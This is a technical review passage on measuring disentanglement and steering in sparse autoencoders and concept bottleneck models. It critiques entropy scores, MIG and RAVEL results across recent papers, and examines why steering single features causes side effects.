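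The main data set consists of questions about 1,000 invented people. The concept is the type of fact a question asks for, and there are six types, such as birth date and employer. A harder task uses 20 relations between people, such as "mentor of", and its questions combine two of these relations. The autoencoders have 10,000 free features for the first task and 100,000 for the second.

Yang and colleagues measured disentanglement with the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares the most informative unit for a concept with the second most informative.

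| Task | MIG with concept labels | MIG without |
|---|---|---|
| Six types of fact | 0.173 | 0.000 |
| Twenty relations | 0.035 | 0.004 |

The same kind of dictionary can have both a MIG of zero and the high D that Mueller and colleagues found for ordinary autoencoders. Suppose ten features among 10,000 all respond to the same concept and nothing else, and are equally informative about it. D is then 1 and C is 0.75, but MIG is 0 because the second-best feature is as good as the best. MIG is therefore much lower than D for any representation that splits its concepts, and it can't show whether the ordinary autoencoder's features were entangled.

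The score of 0.173 is also far from perfect. If each slot were on for its own type of fact and off for the other five, MIG would be about 0.93, assuming that all six types are equally common and that MIG treats each as present or absent. Yet in layer 6 the correct slot was the most active one for every type of fact on the test questions. Both results are possible because the training only requires the correct slot to be more active than the others. The other slots' activity can still vary with the type of fact and so carry information about it, which lowers the score.

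Yang and colleagues also report the effective number of features for each concept, which they calculate from average activations instead of importances. The labelled autoencoder used about one feature per concept, and the ordinary one used hundreds to thousands.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. The formula for the labelled autoencoder covers only its six slots, so the result could never exceed six, however much information about the concept the free features also contained. The ordinary autoencoder's result could have reached the thousands only if the calculation covered its whole dictionary. Average activations can also mislead, because a feature that is equally active on every question gives a probe no information but still counts towards every concept.

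It is also unclear how Yang and colleagues computed MIG for an ordinary autoencoder, since they define it over the supervised slots and an ordinary autoencoder has none. If they scored the six units in the same positions as those slots, MIG would probably be near zero regardless of what the other 10,000 features had learned.

### What a fair comparison requires

An autoencoder has about ten times as many features as there are neurons, so it can get a higher D by chance alone. Computing D for a random autoencoder would measure this effect. Mueller and colleagues list the random autoencoder as a baseline for MCC but don't mention it when they discuss D.

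Another solution is to score the same number of features from each method. *From Core to Detail* (2026) does this for image models of different sizes by keeping ten coordinates from each. If a model has more than ten, it keeps those with the highest entropy. This selection requires no labels, so it doesn't favour the concepts being scored. All models are scored on the same 20,000 images with the same kind of forest. On a data set of simple shapes, the paper's new method ties with the best older model on MIG but has a lower DCI score, so the result of even a well-matched comparison can depend on the measure.

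Completeness also needs a correction for the number of components. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) trained the same kind of image model with 10, 20 and 30 components. On Shapes3D, completeness fell from 0.79 to 0.70 and then barely changed, at 0.69, while informativeness stayed the same. If the logarithms have the number of components as their base, the effective number of components per concept rose from 1.6 to 2.5 and then to 2.8, so splitting increased even when completeness barely changed. On Cars3D, completeness rose as components were added.

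The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. In AlignSAE, with the same training procedure, the correct slot was the most active 24% of the time at the first layer and 100% at layer 6. Mueller and colleagues used the final layer for their sparse shift autoencoders and a middle layer for the others. They acknowledge this confound and explain that the other types had generally done worse on the final layer in pilot experiments. Giving each method its best layer is a reasonable way to compare methods at their best, but it can't show that sparse shift training caused any difference in scores.

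A fair comparison requires using the same probe for every representation, but that may not be enough. Impurity-based importances favour features with many distinct values, so the same forest may treat a ReLU feature that is active on half of all inputs differently from a Top-K feature that is zero on 98% of them.

The number of examples also matters more for sparse features. If each sentence supplies one set of activations, a feature active on 0.2% of inputs would be active on about two of 1,007 sentences, too few to tell whether it responds to tense, sentiment or something else.

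Comparisons also need a rule for dead features. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports infinite DCI values for several image models with dead coordinates. For one type of model, it averages the two training runs with finite values and leaves out the third. On a data set with many such failures, it omits the score. Dropping runs can bias the comparison, because runs with dead coordinates may differ from the rest in other ways. Dropping them is also unnecessary, since a dead feature has zero weight in D and the code can skip it.

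*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) shows how to compare sparse autoencoders by varying one property at a time, although its score doesn't use entropy. The score measures how strongly features respond to the difference between two contrasting stories about the same subject. To compare types of autoencoder, the paper uses 36 from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, all with about 65,000 features. To compare sizes, it uses 15 of the same type from the same layer, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features.

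Larger dictionaries scored higher, and Gulko and colleagues infer that they separate concepts better. But the score uses only the most reactive feature, and the maximum of 65,000 values tends to be larger than the maximum of 4,000 even when the features are no better. Comparing dictionaries that differ only in size doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Models with one unit per concept

Concept bottleneck models first predict a list of named concepts from an image, such as "red" or "has a beard", and then classify the image using only those predictions. Each concept has its own unit, so there are as many features as concepts, which is the case the entropy scores suit best.

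Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many researchers now get the labels from a model trained on images and text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) used D to test this practice. They compared one model trained on human labels with four that used automatic labels, on rendered shapes (Shapes3D), celebrity faces (CelebA) and photographs of birds (CUB). They computed D with a non-linear probe, such as a random forest, and averaged over five runs.

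| Source of the concept labels | D, Shapes3D (42 concepts) | D, CelebA (39 concepts) | D, CUB (112 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| CLIP, in the LaBo model | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CLIP, in the LF-CBM model | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The gap is large on every data set. On the bird photographs, a D of 0.75 means about 3 concepts per unit, and a D of 0.18 means about 48. Grounding DINO is the only automatic method that comes close to human labels, and it does so only on birds, where its labels were also the most accurate. There it found 90% of the concepts humans had marked, and 97% of its labels were right. On Shapes3D, only 18% of its labels were right, and D was 0.24.

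Accuracy on the final task would not have revealed the problem. On CelebA, the LF-CBM model's D was less than half that of the model with human labels, but it classified faces slightly better (an F1 score of 0.99 against 0.95).

Part of the gap may come from units failing to detect concepts rather than mixing them. Across the data sets, models with a low D also tended to predict the concepts badly. If a unit for "striped wing" doesn't detect striped wings, the forest has to rely on other units to predict them, and its importances spread across those units.

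Natural correlations between concepts could also explain why human labels reach only 0.74 on faces, where goatees and beards usually occur together. Debole and colleagues therefore compute a second score, which compares R with the matrix obtained when the true labels serve as the features. This control is sensible as long as each probe is given one label at a time, because a probe that receives all of them would copy the label it has to predict, and the comparison matrix would not show the correlations. On this score, where lower is better, the human-labelled model still ranks first on every data set.

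Even a model with one accurate unit per concept can carry information that D doesn't measure. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a data set with 158 classes but only 40 labelled concepts. A classifier given the true concept labels is right about 12% of the time, because many classes share the same concepts. Models that pass on each concept as a yes or no reach 9% to 10%, while those that pass on numbers between yes and no, or longer lists of numbers, reach 71% to 75% with about the same accuracy on the concepts. The extra accuracy must come from information about the class that the numbers carry in addition to the concept, and a unit for "wheel" could score 1 on D while carrying such information.

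Alshami and colleagues measure purity with a gap similar to MIG, which is a concept's agreement with its best unit minus its agreement with its second-best unit. The yes-or-no models are purer than the others on every data set, but they can also do less when they have too few concepts.

### Entropy scores for concepts without labels

Some concept bottleneck models use a sparse autoencoder to discover their concepts, so there are no labels from which to compute D. Alshami and colleagues tested one substitute, the concept polysemantic entropy, on five models, three of them based on sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they take the 15 images that activate it most, cut out the regions responsible, and have a vision-language model describe each region in a few words. They then merge similar descriptions and compute the normalised entropy of the merged set. A feature whose regions all get the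 same description scores 0.

By this measure, all five models were highly polysemantic, and two of the autoencoder-based ones were among the worst. In user studies from the papers that introduced these models, however, people found the features mostly consistent. Alshami and colleagues trust the user studies and attribute the conflict to flaws in the measure. The cut-outs depend on an arbitrary threshold, and a description can group things that look different or miss a detail that the regions share. Entropy is sensitive to such errors because every stray description adds to the tail of small shares.

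Their own alternative doesn't use the descriptions. It represents the 15 regions as vectors from an image model and checks whether these form clearly separate clusters. The results agree better with the user studies, but they developed this method because the earlier score disagreed with those same studies. An independent test would use features whose meanings the experimenters had set themselves, as Joshi and colleagues did for D.

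Alshami and colleagues also score the autoencoder's dictionary directly. The score is one minus the average similarity between the directions that features add to the reconstruction, counting negative similarities as zero. They describe it as a check for redundancy, not a measure of meaning. It is a weak check for large dictionaries. A feature with nine exact copies among 16,384 features, and unrelated to all the others, would still score above 0.999. Random directions in 512 dimensions would score about 0.98.

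## Does a high score predict that one concept can be changed alone?

An importance matrix describes how probes use features, but the model itself may use them differently or not at all. For example, a feature may be active only in past-tense sentences, yet change the sentiment of the text when a researcher increases its activation. To find out how the model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene by changing the feature while the model runs (steering it) and observing the effect.

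The disentanglement score D also doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder's decoder. It is calculated from when each feature is active, which the encoder determines, but steering a feature adds its decoder direction to the model's activations. If someone shuffled the decoder directions among the features, D would stay the same, but steering the tense feature would have a different effect.

Training connects the encoder and decoder only loosely. For example, the decoder direction of a tense feature could include some negative sentiment if a second feature, active in the same sentences, cancelled it. The autoencoder would still reconstruct the activations well, and both features would look like pure tense features. Steering the first feature alone would make the text more negative, because the second would not cancel the added sentiment.

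### Steering one feature at a time

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the high D they had measured carried over to steering. For each of the 11 concept values, such as "past" or "science", they took the feature that correlated best with it in their MCC test and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used the decoder to turn the features back into activations, and added back the part of the original activations that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that any change in the model's behaviour would come from the steering.

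After the model finished its calculation, linear probes on its final layer gave the log-odds of every concept value. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and no better than chance for the others.

Since D was high and completeness was low, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a single feature might not move its target concept much, because the feature carries only part of that concept, but should leave other concepts alone. Instead, steering generally raised the log-odds of the target but also moved many unrelated concepts.

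The effects also show up in generated text. After the prompt "Once upon a time," Gemma-2-2B normally continued with a story about a box of pencils. Steering a Top-K autoencoder's science feature changed this to a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When the autoencoder was trained on sentences in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the same steering produced a story about a girl who had a heart condition and was "brave", so the sentiment may have shifted along with the subject.

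### Selectivity and independence

Let S_ij be the change in the log-odds of value j after steering the top feature for value i. Mueller and colleagues define two ratios:

selectivity of feature i = |S_ii| / (sum of |S_ij| over the values j of all other concepts)

independence of value i = |S_ii| / (sum of |S_ji| over the same values j)

Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its target with its effects on other concepts. Independence compares the effect of a value's own feature on that value with the effects of other concepts' features on it. Both measures leave other values of the same concept out of their sums, because changing one value should affect the others. For example, making a text more scientific should make it less like news.

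Neither ratio has an upper limit, because the denominator doesn't include the effect on the target. A selectivity of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the side effects together. The sums have seven to nine terms, so a feature that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14.

The table shows the mean scores when the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data was 0.1, with the highest individual score in brackets.

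| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Independence, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects sum to about 3.4 times the intended effect. If steering raised the log-odds of science by 2, the changes in the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment would sum to about 6.9, or roughly 1 each. This sum somewhat overstates the side effects, because a single shift from present to past tense usually counts twice, once for each value. For the Top-K autoencoder, the side effects sum to only 1.2 times the intended effect on Pythia, but 2.2 times on Gemma.

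D was high for all three types, so it did not predict that one would be almost three times as selective as the others on Pythia. Mueller and colleagues take the highest scores as evidence that each type recovers at least one concept selectively. This interpretation seems lenient for the ReLU autoencoder, whose best feature on Pythia has side effects 2.6 times as large as its intended effect.

Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, mean selectivity rose in four of the six combinations of model and autoencoder and fell in two. The results table has no rows for neurons, probe directions or random directions, so it's hard to say how selective a good feature could have been. Labelling more concepts adds terms to the denominator of selectivity and so can only lower it, whereas D rises when the feature ignores the added concepts.

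### Steering two features at once

One possible cause of side effects is that features interact inside the model. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately, adding their effects on a concept, and comparing the sum with the effect of steering both at once. If the two match, they call the features disjoint. They used five steering strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every model and autoencoder. They had expected more interaction when the concepts were correlated in training, but found none.

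The effects of steering two features can add up exactly even when neither feature is selective. Suppose steering feature A raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, while steering feature B raises them by 0.5 and 3. If steering both raises them by 2.5 and 4, the features are disjoint, but each still changes both concepts.

If effects are additive and scale with steering strength, a combination of features can be selective even when no single feature is. For example, a researcher could steer A at full strength and B at minus one third, which would leave positive sentiment unchanged and raise science by about 1.8.

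For the sparse shift autoencoders, additivity is nearly guaranteed, because they and the probes both use the model's final layer. Steering feature i adds some multiple of its decoder direction dᵢ to the activations. This changes the output of a linear probe for value j, with weights wⱼ, by the same multiple of wⱼ · dᵢ, so the effects of steering two features add exactly, whatever the features represent. The result is more informative for the ReLU and Top-K autoencoders, which work on a middle layer.

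The effects of suppressing several features may not always add up. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three features that each seem to steer the same kind of content. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers on control tasks intact. Suppressing all three removed the content from recipes and tyre instructions, leaving grammatical sentence structures filled with placeholder words. The steering was very strong, but the result suggests that features can substitute for one another, so tests of single features would underestimate their joint effect.

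### Explanations for the side effects

One explanation is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that detect something in the input from features that control the output. It gives each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much more likely those tokens become after steering the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,").

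In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly detected concepts in the input, while features in the last third mostly controlled the output. In one early layer, a feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering it moderately had no recognisable effect, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school". In a later layer, a feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

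Choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for fluency, adherence to instructions and the presence of the concept. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their results with scores published by the benchmark's creators. In their own runs, the AxBench score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

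This distinction explains weak steering better than it explains side effects. Steering a feature that only detects a concept should have little effect, but steering the features in the experiment changed other concepts as well as their targets. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen for control. They used gradients to calculate how strongly each feature's activation influenced the final-layer probe for a concept, then steered the most influential feature. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. Gradient selection is based only on the size of the effect on the target, so a method that also penalised side effects might find better features.

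Another possibility is that the steering was too strong. Five times the maximum activation is far outside the model's normal range, and a damaged model may change in many ways at once. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, one feature's effect seemed to rise and then fall as the steering got stronger, but this pattern came only from the model breaking down.

Later layers might also mix concepts that were separate at the steered layer. For example, steering a pure tense feature in a middle layer could change a story's sentiment because later layers use tense to compute sentiment.

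In the sparse shift results, selectivity was only 0.29 on Pythia and 0.37 on Gemma. Steering strength and later layers can't easily explain these low scores. Doubling the steering strength doubles every |wⱼ · dᵢ|, which leaves the ratio unchanged. If the steering and the probes use the same activations, there are no later layers between them. The decoder directions must therefore overlap with the probe directions of several concepts.

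Part of that overlap could come from the probes. A probe learns its weights from ordinary activations, and steering pushes activations to values on which the probe hasn't been tested. Its output may then change without a matching change in the text. *RAPTOR* (2026) steers models until a probe is almost certain that a concept is present or absent. It notes that success on the probe doesn't guarantee good text, so it adds a separate evaluation by a language model. A similar evaluation of all four concepts in steered text would show how many of the side effects a reader would notice.

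D might also be inflated, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Large dictionaries can get a high D by chance, and D averages over many features while the steering test uses only one per concept value. The experiment covers only four concepts, in artificial sentences and two small models. It shows that a high D doesn't guarantee selective steering, but not how often steering fails to be selective in larger models and ordinary text.

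### Changing one attribute of a city

A different test replaces a feature's value with a value it takes on another input. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use entities with several known attributes, such as cities with a country, language and continent. They run a model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the values of the features that supposedly represent the continent. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and substitute the recorded values. If the model now answers "Asia", the features control the continent. They make the same substitution in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

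The cause score is the proportion of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new value. The isolation score is the proportion in which the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is the mean of the two. Unlike selectivity, the overall score can't exceed 1, and it depends on the model's answers. It also allows several features per attribute, so a concept split across features isn't necessarily a problem.

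If the model answers every question correctly beforehand, an intervention that does nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so 0.5 overall. In the original experiments on Llama2-7B, an autoencoder with 16,384 features scored 0.49 on new entities and 0.47 on new prompts, no better than doing nothing. The best method scored 0.60 and 0.66. It learned its directions from examples of successful interventions, and its training rewarded leaving other attributes unchanged.

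Larger groups of features generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Side effects may therefore come from how the model stores its knowledge, in which case a better autoencoder wouldn't remove them.

More recent autoencoders score higher. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.71 for a public autoencoder with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, with a cause score of 0.68. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.72 for autoencoders trained on rescaled activations from the same model, with 0.70 for cause and 0.74 for isolation. We can't credit the rise to better training alone, because the model and the autoencoders differ from those of 2024.

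Random baselines make these scores less impressive. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version the decoder directions stayed random, and in another they could move only slightly. These baselines scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. This is likely because the dictionaries had 73,728 features for 2,304 neurons, so a method that selects features using attribute labels can find a useful group even among random directions.

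Reducing feature splitting doesn't seem to help on this test either. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty that reduced splitting, but the autoencoder scored about as well on RAVEL as it did without the penalty. This makes sense if the test can already group the pieces of a split concept together.

Jin and colleagues did find improvements on two other intervention tests, which remove features and measure the damage to probes. But Chanin found that both tests can give autoencoders worse scores as training progresses, so these improvements are weak evidence. The overall RAVEL score is much more repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across five runs on the same autoencoder, compared with 0.019 for the cause score alone. Chanin couldn't check whether RAVEL tracks an autoencoder's true quality, because RAVEL requires a real language model, and nobody knows the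 true features of such a model.

### Predicting which features steer well

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of interpretability and steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from examples, then measured how well that description predicted when the feature was active in new text. This score doesn't use entropy or concept labels. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

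The two rankings agreed weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. In a random pair of the autoencoders, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and slightly negative in some of the least sparse groups.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering. On Gemma-2-2B, the steering score rose from 0.13 to 0.33. They report that the link between interpretability and steering vanished after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. However, this correlation compares interpretability with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the final steering score. An autoencoder that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the more interpretable autoencoders could still steer better after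 selection.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) compares association and steering more directly. It measures how 270 autoencoder features correlate with a driving model's planned path in unedited scenes, then steers each feature to see how the path changes. For sideways displacement, the correlation and the steering effect had the same sign for 60% of the features. For the path's curvature, the figure was only 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. Increasing a feature that is more active when the planned path curves left may therefore make the path curve right.

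Feature splitting may be one reason association is a poor guide to steering. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, took the 100 features most associated with a behaviour and replaced the lower half with features drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original 100. A few would probably do so by luck, but Liu and colleagues also chose replacements deliberately, adding features whose decoder directions were similar to those of the top-ranked ones, on the theory that these were pieces of the same concept. On Llama-2-7B, this raised the success rate at making text less toxic from 81% to 85% with one ranking method. Most of the other gains were smaller, and with the same ranking method the rate on Gemma-2-2B hardly changed.

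Decoder directions can also help predict how much steering a feature needs for a fixed effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) does this by measuring how crowded the region around each feature's decoder direction is, without running the language model. The rank correlations are up to 0.55 in absolute value. The prediction is weaker in deep layers, and on Qwen3-8B it shows only whether a feature responds to steering, not which responsive features need more. It also concerns the effect on the target, so it can't identify features that leave other concepts unchanged.
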